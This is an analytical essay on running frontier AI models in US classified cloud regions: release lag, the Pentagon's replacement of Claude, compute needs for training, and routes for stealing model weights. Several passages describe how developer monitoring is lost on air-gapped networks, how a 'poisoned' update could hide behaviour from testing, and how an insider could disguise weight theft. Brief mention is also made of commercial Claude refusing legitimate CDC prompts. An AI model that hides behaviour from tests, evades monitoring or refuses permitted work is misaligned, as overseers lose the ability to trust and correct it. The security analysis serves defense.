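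On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as a semi-official term for the most classified systems.

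The announcement was partly a statement of intentions. Some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the department gave no dates or prices. In a letter asking for the full terms, US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. She also complained that the department had disclosed little beyond its right to put the technology to any "lawful operational use". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agreements restrict copying the weights or require deleting them when a contract ends.

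### Which models run there in late 2026

There seems to be no public list of the models in classified regions, but announcements and officials' remarks give a partial picture:

- GPT-5.2 has been in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds since January. It appears to be the newest model there with a published date.
- Users of Maven, a military software platform from Palantir, had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok by September, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him without version numbers.
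- Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash were within Google's approved scope at Impact Level 6 in April, again without version numbers.
- Claude still ran in a small and shrinking share of the Defense Department's classified systems in September. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model, in the spring, but the reports don't establish whether it ran on a classified network.

GenAI.mil, the department's best-known AI service, is not on this list. It has offered Gemini since December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok since August 2026, but all three are cleared only to Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 5 does not cover classified data, so GenAI.mil's growth figures don't measure how many people use frontier models on SIPRNet or JWICS.

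Officials plan to extend frontier models to those networks. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior AI official, described adding models to GenAI.mil at Impact Levels 6 and 7. In September, this was still planned work when the deputy under secretary, James Mazol, said the department would "proliferate" frontier models on SIPRNet, on JWICS and in special access programs, which are even more restricted.

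A shortage of computing power may slow the rollout of frontier models in classified regions. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley: "We don't have the capacity." Stanley was talking about the department and the whole industry, but a classified region is less flexible than either because it can't use accelerators from an unclassified region when demand rises. He wants the department to choose models of the right size for each task. In a region with few accelerators, that could mean most users get a smaller model and only some get the best one.

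### Measuring the release lag

The release lag is the time between a model's public release and its availability in a classified region. The table uses the developers' public release dates and the dates that providers or laboratories gave for classified use.

| Model | Public release | Classified system | Available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure Top Secret | Installed May 2024; authorized January 2025 | 14 months to installation, 22 to authorization |
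| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Azure Top Secret | January 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | AWS Top Secret | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Gemini | Version not given | Google's air-gapped cloud | May 2025 | Unknown |
| o3 | April 2025 | Venado (a laboratory machine) | August 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | January 2026 | About 5 weeks |

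The lag has fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. Most of the early delay came from setting up and authorizing the service that runs the models, which a provider has to do only once. GPT-5.2 went into a service that officials had approved a year earlier. Five weeks is also too short for a typical new authorization, so officials probably treated the model as an update to the existing service.

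The table has only five measured lags, and they may not be typical, because companies have more reason to publicize a fast release than a slow one. They may not have announced models that arrived late or never arrived. A company may also announce that a model is "available" before an agency's own official lets its analysts use it.

A release lag can be negative, meaning that a model reaches a classified region before the public gets it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 for a limited group working on cyber defense, and government agencies had access before the public did. If a developer delivered such a model to a classified region, cleared users would have it before everyone outside except the developer and its chosen partners.

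### How quickly the classified copy falls behind

The age of the models analysts use depends on how often new ones arrive, as well as on the lag between release and arrival. If each model arrives one month after release and the region gets a new one every six months, the newest model there is between one and seven months old, and four months old on average.

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A classified region whose newest model is more than about three months behind the frontier may therefore offer nothing better than a free open-weight model.

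GPT-5.2 was almost a year old by that date. If it was still the newest model in Microsoft's classified clouds, an agency could probably have got better benchmark results by importing an open model and running it on rented servers. The versions of ChatGPT in Maven suggest that Microsoft may have added newer models without announcing them. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that agencies already had the GPT-5.6 series for unclassified use by August.

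The open model that was three months behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro, poses a political problem because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. An agency that refuses to run Chinese weights on a Top Secret network can therefore tolerate a longer lag before its closed model loses its advantage over open ones. Michael described open models as a new part of the department's effort, so officials evidently don't see them only as a fallback.

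A classified region often holds one of a developer's less valuable model copies, and someone who steals a model no better than a free one gains little. The newest weights, including those of unreleased models, are worth the most. On the evidence so far, they usually reach a classified region after they are already on the developer's commercial servers.

Custom models may be an exception. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and the court contrasts these refusals with the tailored Claude Gov. A foreign intelligence service might want a version that refuses less even after better general-purpose models were free, although it could also fine-tune an open model to refuse much less.

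### What a model loses inside

A model in a classified region can't search the web. It can use only its training data and what its users give it, so its answers may miss a coup that happened last week unless someone imports the news. Agencies can partly make up for this with retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In a classified region, those documents can include intelligence that is unavailable to public models.

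A provider's supporting features can arrive later than the model. When Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud, it had a console, a testing area and a tool for filtering responses. AWS had not yet added Knowledge Bases, its managed retrieval service, or Agents, which lets models carry out multistep tasks. Customers who wanted retrieval had to build more of it themselves. One official told Vincent that even on unclassified government systems, work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude could take four hours, partly because GenAI.mil had no programming interface and couldn't connect to an email inbox.

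The developer also loses its ability to watch for misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three kinds of protection on the commercial version of Claude:

1. Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended.
2. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.
3. Users agree to a policy on what they may use the model for.

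Training carries over to a classified network because its effects are in the weights. Monitoring mostly doesn't carry over. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Usage restrictions remain in the contract, but Anthropic can't enforce them technically because it has no direct view of how the department uses the model.

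The provider doesn't fill this gap for the developer. AWS promises Bedrock customers that it won't keep their queries or share them with the companies that made the models. An intelligence agency would almost certainly need this promise, because its queries reveal what it knows and what it wants to find out. But if a user systematically collected a model's answers to copy its abilities, the only evidence would be in logs that the agency controls.

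OpenAI has negotiated a different arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own "safety stack" and keeps cleared employees "in the loop". OpenAI argues that this makes its restrictions easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. The public can't check this account without the full contract. Still, it suggests that a developer can keep some oversight if it has cleared staff and negotiates a role inside the classified network. Those staff would have to do the monitoring there, and they couldn't freely share a suspicious prompt with uncleared colleagues.

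Fixes are also slower. The deployed Claude models don't learn or change from use, and Anthropic can't patch them like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud provider and the Defense Department then test each new model before approving it, giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

When Anthropic learned that a model had refused the CDC's prompts, it worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. On a Top Secret network, Anthropic could have learned of such prompts only from cleared people or from a description written for release outside the network. A newly discovered way around a model's restrictions is a worse problem, because the commercial copy may get a new filter while the classified copy keeps running without it.

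Some of this loss benefits the customer. A static model can't change in the middle of an operation, and its test results stay valid for as long as the agency keeps the same weights and settings.

### Replacing Claude

According to Federal News Network, Anthropic's models were the first from any AI company to reach the Pentagon's classified systems, and for a time the military relied only on them. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. In early March, the Defense Department's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

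Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week. The military took much longer. The original 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, and on September 10 Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago".

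The air gap probably explains only a small part of the difference, since copying a replacement model into a region takes hours or days. The civilian agencies mostly used Claude as a chatbot or office tool, which is easy to switch off, but contractors on classified networks had built it into larger systems. They would have had to retest each system with a new model, because it would answer the same prompts differently. Some users were also reluctant to switch. Federal News Network reported in May that officials across the government widely regarded Anthropic's tools as better than its competitors', and that military users had been slow to give them up.

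Michael later said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. His account isn't neutral, because he had led the negotiations against Anthropic. Still, a newer ChatGPT could well have outperformed the older Claude models Maven had been using. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. If agencies now build systems that work with several models, the next replacement should be quicker.

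The episode leaves little doubt that the government controls a model once it is installed. The department chose when to stop using Claude in each system and kept using it for months after calling it a security risk. Anthropic could not have switched it off. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models without restrictions. A developer that places weights in a classified region should assume that the government can keep using them during a dispute and may have legal means to demand more.

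The developer also needs to know what happens to the weights after a model is removed. Copies could remain in backups, in a second region or on a contractor's servers. Anthropic can't inspect those systems remotely, so it would have to rely on cleared people inside to confirm that every copy is gone. If the copies were encrypted with a single key, deleting that key would be easier to verify, but any unencrypted copy would still be usable.

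### The dispute over restrictions and trust

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions for national security customers but still prohibited both. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

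The department wanted the right to use any model for all lawful purposes. Hegseth said no supplier should hold a veto over military decisions. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which he took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Since Anthropic has no access to usage logs, asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could have found out how the military was using its model.

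The department's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", with harmful behavior trained into it.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws:

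- On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. It noted that the department could test each new model and was free to choose another supplier.
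- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch: the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". It needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive acts and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

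On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The appeals court's point about new versions applies to every developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, whether or not the designation was justified. An agency can freeze a model to remove the developer's influence, but the model then falls behind. To keep up, the agency has to accept new weights every few months from a company whose training it can't observe, and rely on testing to find problems. Those tests could miss hidden behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The district court accepted this when it observed that many defense suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

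### Serving the public from an enclave

Every deployment described here serves government personnel or cleared contractors. They send prompts and receive answers inside the classified network, so nothing crosses the boundary in ordinary use. The May 2026 agreements follow the same pattern, and Amazon is extending it to companies through a Secret cloud where contractors can run models on their own classified data.

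A developer that wanted to keep its only copy of a model in a classified region and still sell access to the public would have to move each question up from the internet and each answer back down to the low side. Transfers down to the low side need review and approval.

Having people review every answer would be impractical at this scale. GenAI.mil's users generated "tens of millions" of prompts in its first five months. If the total was 30 million, the service produced about 200,000 answers a day. A reviewer spending one minute on each could check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the service would need more than 400 reviewers every day, and users would wait minutes or hours for a reply. A popular public chatbot handles far more traffic.

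An automated guard could keep up but would miss some classified content. The developer could avoid this by using a separate enclave that holds its weights and no government data. The guard would then only need to stop the weights from leaving, and a limit on outgoing data could help because answers are far smaller than the weights. The enclave would be built and run like a classified region but would not be one. It would not need a connection to SIPRNet or JWICS, and no agency would have a reason to sponsor its authorization.

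Public users also expect models to do more than produce text. A chatbot that searches the web sends queries and retrieves pages, and an agent working on a program may exchange hundreds of messages with other computers. An enclave would have to check all of this traffic or offer the public a model without these abilities, much like the one cleared analysts have now.

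## Training a frontier model inside a classified region

Training a frontier model from scratch takes tens of thousands of accelerators working on one job for months, far more than serving a finished model does. No developer has announced such a run inside a classified region. The Pentagon is planning for developers to fine-tune copies of their finished models on classified data, which is a much smaller job.

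### How many accelerators a run needs

A short formula gives the number of accelerators:

N = C / (p × u × t)

- N is the number of accelerators.
- C is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run.
- p is each accelerator's peak speed, in operations per second.
- u is utilization, the share of that peak which the accelerators reach in practice. They lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from each other.
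- t is the length of the run in seconds.

A training run of 5×10^26 operations lasting 100 days would need about 58,000 accelerators and draw roughly 100 megawatts. This assumes that each accelerator has a peak of 2.5×10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. At 40% utilization, it completes 10^15 useful operations per second, or 8.64×10^21 over the 8.64 million seconds of the run. The power estimate assumes 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and networking.

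This example matches the largest known run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. Its estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025, is 4.6×10^26. The largest known run has therefore hardly grown since early 2025, though this probably reflects secrecy more than a pause in growth. Developers disclose so little about many models that Epoch AI has to infer the computing used from benchmark scores. When it tested this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

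Over the longer period since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that rate continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have reached 2.5×10^27 operations by July 2026. The table applies the formula to runs of four sizes, keeping the same chips and 100-day duration. Newer chips would reduce the number of chips needed in the last two rows.

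| Run | Operations | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5×10^26 | 17,000 | 31 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 58,000 | 100 megawatts |
| Trend for July 2026 | 2.5×10^27 | 290,000 | 520 megawatts |
| Trend for July 2027 | 1.25×10^28 | 1.4 million | 2,600 megawatts |

A longer run needs fewer chips, so an operator short of them could halve the number by training for 200 days. The model would then be more than three months older when first used. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that developers could use more chips or clusters if runs stop getting longer.

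A very capable model doesn't always need the largest training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked the other companies' improved methods.

Those improvements come from experiments, which also require accelerators. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. A developer could save classified capacity by experimenting outside the region and doing only the final run inside it. But the training recipe would then be stored on ordinary systems, and a state with enough chips of its own could steal it and train a similar model without access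 to the original weights.

### Accelerators in classified facilities

Providers don't publish how many accelerators their classified regions hold. The best-documented classified machines belong to the Energy Department, whose laboratories use them to simulate nuclear weapons. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD accelerators, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, it could complete a training run the size of Claude Opus 4's in about 100 days, or one the size of Grok 4's in about 11 months. The laboratory would have to stop most of its other work, and a machine designed for physics simulations might not reach 40%. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs o3, has only about 2,560 NVIDIA accelerators and would need around eight months to repeat the training of GPT-4.

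The department also has land, and in July 2025 it picked four of its sites for privately built AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. A guarded federal site with its own power would suit a classified cluster, although the plan didn't require the data centers to be classified. In June 2026, NNSA and AWS launched a Secret cloud environment for nuclear weapons information. Amazon expects it to hold the agency's first workloads for the Genesis Mission, the department's program for applying AI to science and energy, but hasn't said how large the environment is.

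AWS has by far the largest published plan for new capacity. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers (insideHPC, *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing*, 2025). heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* compares that capacity with 13 to 26 typical large data centers. The budget is large enough to fill the buildings with accelerators. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, which is somewhat less per gigawatt than the government plan.

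At 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, 1.3 gigawatts could power about 720,000 accelerators, enough for twelve simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. But AWS will divide the capacity among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and GovCloud is unclassified. Amazon hasn't published the shares. If each region received a third, split equally among three sites, each site would have about 144 megawatts. That would be enough for one Grok 4-size run if every chip at the site worked on it, but too little for the run the trend implies a year later.

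The power needed also depends on the chip. AWS plans to offer both NVIDIA hardware and its own Trainium chips. Its New Carlisle site, which runs on Trainium, draws about 1.6 kilowatts for computing power equal to one NVIDIA H100, an older chip with about two-fifths of the speed assumed above. At that rate, the 100-megawatt run would need nearly 230 megawatts.

AWS planned to break ground in 2026. It reported no construction progress when it mentioned the investment again at its public-sector conference in June, and it has not identified the sites or their power source in its announcements. A cluster of this size would be hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks commercial AI data centers using satellite images and permit filings, and a foreign intelligence service can do at least as well.

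In August 2026, AWS and NVIDIA added a more specific promise of 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure for work at Impact Level 6 and above. Amazon doesn't say when the GPUs will be delivered or how they will be divided between Secret and Top Secret. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes the order as part of an expansion that will bring 2 million Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra GPUs to AWS in 2027 and 2028, so the government's GPUs will probably come from the same generations.

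If AWS put all 100,000 chips in one cluster, and they ran at the speed in the worked example, they could repeat Grok 4's training in 58 days. The run that the trend implies for July 2027 would take them about four years, or one year if they were four times as fast. The order would therefore give the government enough chips to train a 2025 frontier model at about the time the chips arrive, but not a 2027 or 2028 one.

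Commercial sites are already well past this size. Epoch AI puts the largest, Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100 equivalents in late May 2026, around five times what the Grok 4-size run needs. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A determined government could therefore buy enough accelerators, but it would have more trouble putting them together in one accredited building with enough power.

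### Data, code and broken parts

Training data moves up to the high side, which is the easier direction. A cross-domain device running at 10 gigabits per second could move 50 trillion tokens of text, or about 200 terabytes, in under two days. Video takes far more space. Moving 10 petabytes of it would occupy the same device for three months, so carrying it in on drives would make more sense. The developer needs to import most of this data only once, since later runs can reuse it.

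Inspection is harder, because no one can read 50 trillion tokens. The operator would have to rely on malware scans and the developer's earlier filtering, and neither reliably catches documents that an attacker planted to influence the model. A developer has the same problem on its own servers, but the official who accredits a region full of government secrets may be less willing to accept the risk.

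Code is a more persistent difficulty because engineers keep changing it during a run. They fix crashes, adjust settings when learning becomes unstable, and add tools to measure progress. Outside a classified region, they can test and deploy a change within minutes. If they write the code on the low side, every change has to pass through the transfer service, and officials may consider some changes significant enough to need fresh approval. The Defense Department's Citadel environment, which uses an automated service to move software from unclassified to Secret systems, shows that the transfer itself can be quick.

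The alternative is to write the training code inside the region. The researchers would then need clearances, which many could not get, and copies of all the software libraries and coding tools they normally download. Their improvements could leave the region only after review, so the company would gradually end up with two versions of its training code. Its best engineers would probably work on the version outside the region, because more of them could see it.

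Oracle offers superclusters for large-scale model training in its Isolated Region, where platform updates are infrequent. The infrequent updates should cause little trouble as long as the developer can freely change its own code running on the platform. A fault in a network driver would cause more trouble, because the developer might have to wait for Oracle's next update package.

Hardware also fails often at this scale. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about three-quarters of them to hardware. At the same rate per chip, a run on 58,000 accelerators would stop about 27 times a day. Software restarts most jobs from the last checkpoint, but technicians still have to find and replace the faulty parts.

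The operator of a commercial data center can send a failed accelerator back to the manufacturer for diagnosis. A classified site may have to keep or destroy any part that could have stored classified data. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so officials might agree to release a failed accelerator, but the board can also contain storage that retains data. If 5% of 58,000 accelerators failed in a year, the site would need about 2,900 spares, which is expensive but affordable for a project of this size. Losing the manufacturer's diagnosis could be a bigger problem, because a defect that affects thousands of chips might go unexplained unless the manufacturer sent cleared engineers to the site.

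### Reinforcement learning without outside tools

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software or people score the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Many tasks require the model to run programs, search the web or use other services. This work needs large numbers of ordinary CPUs beside the accelerators. NVIDIA designed its Vera processors partly for this purpose, and AWS plans to offer them.

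An isolated site has to provide substitutes for the online resources a model would use in training. Engineers can import copies of commonly used software libraries, an index of saved web pages, and simulated versions of email or shopping sites. However, saved pages become outdated and simulated services behave only as their programmers expected, so a model trained on them may be less prepared for real websites and services.

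Human workers are harder to simulate inside the region than websites. Developers hire large numbers of contractors to compare answers and write difficult tasks. To talk to a model inside the region, these contractors would need clearances. They could instead write tasks outside in advance, or judge answers from an older public model, but then they couldn't examine the new model's mistakes. A developer might accept that for mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. For medical advice or prose, it would have to rely more on scoring by other models inside the region.

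### Runs spread over several sites

If no single classified site has enough accelerators, the operator can divide a training run among several sites. Usually, each site processes part of a batch and calculates how the weights should change, and the sites combine their results before starting the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, each site's result is about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 160 seconds, while a training step normally lasts seconds.

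The operator could install many parallel links, each with approved encryption equipment at both ends. Each site could instead work alone for hundreds of training steps before exchanging results, which greatly reduces the traffic between them but may make the model slightly worse. Sites in different classified regions also have to be at the same classification level, so AWS couldn't simply combine its Secret and Top Secret capacity for one run.

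Splitting the run across sites also makes theft of the weights harder to detect or block. In a region that only serves a model, a multi-terabyte transfer between sites is unusual and should attract attention. Such transfers are routine during distributed training, so an insider could hide a copy of the weights in normal traffic. A limit on transfers between enclaves strict enough to block the theft would also block the training.

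### Fine-tuning on classified data

Fine-tuning avoids most of these problems because the developer has already done most of the computation elsewhere. A common estimate of the operations in a training job is six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of classified text, or about 7.5 billion words, would therefore take about 6×10^21 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the number used to train Grok 4.

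Government already has clusters of the right size. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, has 248 H100 GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, for training language models on government tasks (MITRE, 2026). Its published examples are mostly civilian, such as weather modeling and benefits. A classified cluster of the same size could do the fine-tuning job in about 17 hours at 40% utilization. The job might take longer in practice, because adjusting every weight of a trillion-parameter model would nearly fill the GPUs' memory, but it would still finish within days.

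Training tools are also available. Officials have authorized Azure Machine Learning for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, and Amazon promotes its new Secret cloud for contractors partly as a place to train models on sensitive operational data.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the report, which contrasts this with existing use. Models such as Claude already answered questions about classified material, but they did not learn from it. According to The Decoder, the plan has these main elements:

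- An accredited data center would bring together a copy of the model and the classified data.
- The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data.
- Company staff would have access only if they held clearances.
- The Pentagon would first test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data.

OpenAI and xAI were among the possible participants. The Pentagon has not announced that any company has started the classified stage.

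Training on classified data could teach a model things that no public text contains, such as how analysts write about a particular missile program or what a sensor's readings usually mean. But surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could also become part of the weights, and any user might then extract them with the right question. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the policy researcher Aalok Mehta warns about such leaks between people with different clearances.

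His concern is serious because a model cannot reliably limit each user to the information that user is permitted to see. If the training data included material from a restricted compartment, the safe course would be to let only people with access to that compartment use the model. The department would then need a separate version for each group, or a version trained only on material that every user may see.

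Retrieval handles this better because the documents stay in a database, and the software checks each user's permissions before adding any to a prompt. An agency can also correct or delete a document in seconds, whereas removing a fact from trained weights is difficult. Fine-tuning is more useful for skills and style than for individual secrets, so an agency could reasonably use it to teach a model the format of its reports and use retrieval for their contents.

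### Why the new weights can't come back out

Running a company's weights in a classified region does not by itself make them classified, but fine-tuning them on classified data probably does. Under Executive Order 13526, material that restates or incorporates classified information in a new form takes on the classification of its source. Weights that can reproduce a Secret report fit this description fairly well. The government owns the report, so the usual objection that the model is private property does not apply. No published rule settles whether such weights are classified, but an official would have little reason to risk calling them unclassified.

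Commercial use of those weights would then be illegal, and nobody could reliably clean them for release. Thousands of test prompts could reveal that the model had memorized a report, but couldn't rule it out.

The developer keeps its original, unclassified weights outside the region and can go on selling them. The classified version becomes a separate branch, and anything the company learns from it stays inside unless a reviewer approves its release. When a better base model appears, cleared staff have to import it and repeat the fine-tuning. That takes only 17 hours of computing, but retesting the result for each military use would take longer.

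Engineers could keep the two kinds of weights more distinct by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The classified information would then be in a file of perhaps a few gigabytes, and the developer's model would remain identical to the copy outside the region. The agency could delete the adapter without deleting the model, and the contract could state more clearly who owned what. The adapter would still have to stay in the region.

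Classifying the fine-tuned weights would have one advantage for the developer, because the government would have to protect them as its own secret and anyone who leaked them could be prosecuted under the laws on classified information. But the developer would lose control over a file that contained most of its work. Of its employees, only those with clearances could see the file, and a government that considered the model essential would be reluctant to delete it when the contract ended.

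A full training run that used only public and company-owned data would produce weights with no classified information in them, so the developer might expect to take them out of the region and sell access. If the run took place in a shared region, an export reviewer would still have to certify that no government data had got into the files. Certifying this would be much easier at a site that had never held government data.

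### Three answers for a developer

Fine-tuning is feasible now because it needs hundreds of accelerators rather than tens of thousands, existing services support it, and the developer can do it with a small cleared team. The main doubts are about whether agencies should put classified information into a model's weights at all, especially when the data comes from several compartments.

A full training run would need a purpose-built site. The planned AWS capacity might eventually be large enough in total, but agencies will want most of it for their own work, and training across several regions would be slow. Providers know how to build dedicated sites. Amazon offers "AI Factories" at every classification level, and is building an AI zone of up to 150,000 chips in Saudi Arabia with the local company HUMAIN. A similar site in the United States, with one tenant and no government data, could train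 a Grok 4-size model, which the tenant could still release commercially. Its staff would not need government clearances, so non-citizens could work there.

The case against a full run is mainly about delay. Oracle takes about 12 months to build an Isolated Region, and a contractor's Top Secret clearance takes eight on average. These delays are mostly one-time, and the developer could work on both at once. A recurring delay would do more harm. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one, so if slow code changes and missing researchers added more than three months to every new model, the developer would be protecting weights hardly better than those anyone can download for free.

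This argument is hard to answer at present for a company that competes to sell its models. It is weaker for a model that only the government would use, or one so dangerous that its developer would not release it anyway. Neither has to keep pace with a rival's public launch, and either could be worth training at a site that is slower than a commercial one.

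## Which attacks the isolation stops and which it leaves open

A classified region blocks an attacker who tries to break in directly from the internet. It does much less against someone who already has access, and nothing against a thief who targets another copy of the model. RAND collected 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. A strong defense against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. RAND also found that attackers had already used most of the 38 methods against real systems of some kind.

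RAND's list covers only theft. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national program to secure AI, adds malicious modification and sabotage. It also argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

### Intrusion from the internet

Remote attackers usually start by getting a target computer to run their code, often through a software flaw. Researchers reported almost 30,000 critical flaws in the decade before RAND's study. State agencies may also stockpile zero-days, flaws that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't patched.

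The air gap helps against both known and unknown flaws because it removes the path to them. An attacker with a zero-day for the region's storage service still can't send it anything from the internet. Many other defenses work only after someone has found the flaw, so protection against unknown flaws is probably the region's biggest advantage over a commercial data center.

An attacker can still bring code in on a disk, in an update or through a computer already on SIPRNet or JWICS. The attacker then has to get the weights out, and classified networks are less isolated than they are designed to be. Many of them automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one of RAND's experts put the number of unintended connections at about 300 a year. RAND doesn't say how many networks that figure covers or how long the connections lasted. Most may have been too brief to move a model, but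 a capable attacker could wait for one that lasts long enough.

Slow patching helps attackers. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam ransomware criminals broke into systems through flaws that had become known between 2010 and 2012. The theft of data from LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in another program, which its vendor had patched more than two years earlier. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw is, so a region that installs it three months late gives them three months to exploit the flaw. Far fewer people can try this in a classified region than on the internet, but someone who gets inside may find easier targets than in the provider's commercial cloud.

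### Stolen passwords and badly set permissions

A thief who tricks an engineer into revealing a password can use it on a commercial cloud from anywhere. Using a stolen password in a classified region also requires a computer on the right government network, and commercial accounts don't work there. An accomplice or malware inside that network could still use a stolen password, or exploit a software flaw to give an ordinary account administrator access.

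Some attackers forge credentials instead of stealing them. RAND describes an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service in which intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to create fake login tokens and got into accounts at dozens of organizations. A region that keeps separate keys would reject such a token, even if the attacker could reach the region.

Other leaks take little skill to exploit because someone has set the permissions wrongly. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data to the public, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, through an access token that gave more permissions than intended. The same mistake in a classified region would expose files only to other cleared users, which is a large improvement for a developer's weights.

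### Malware on removable drives

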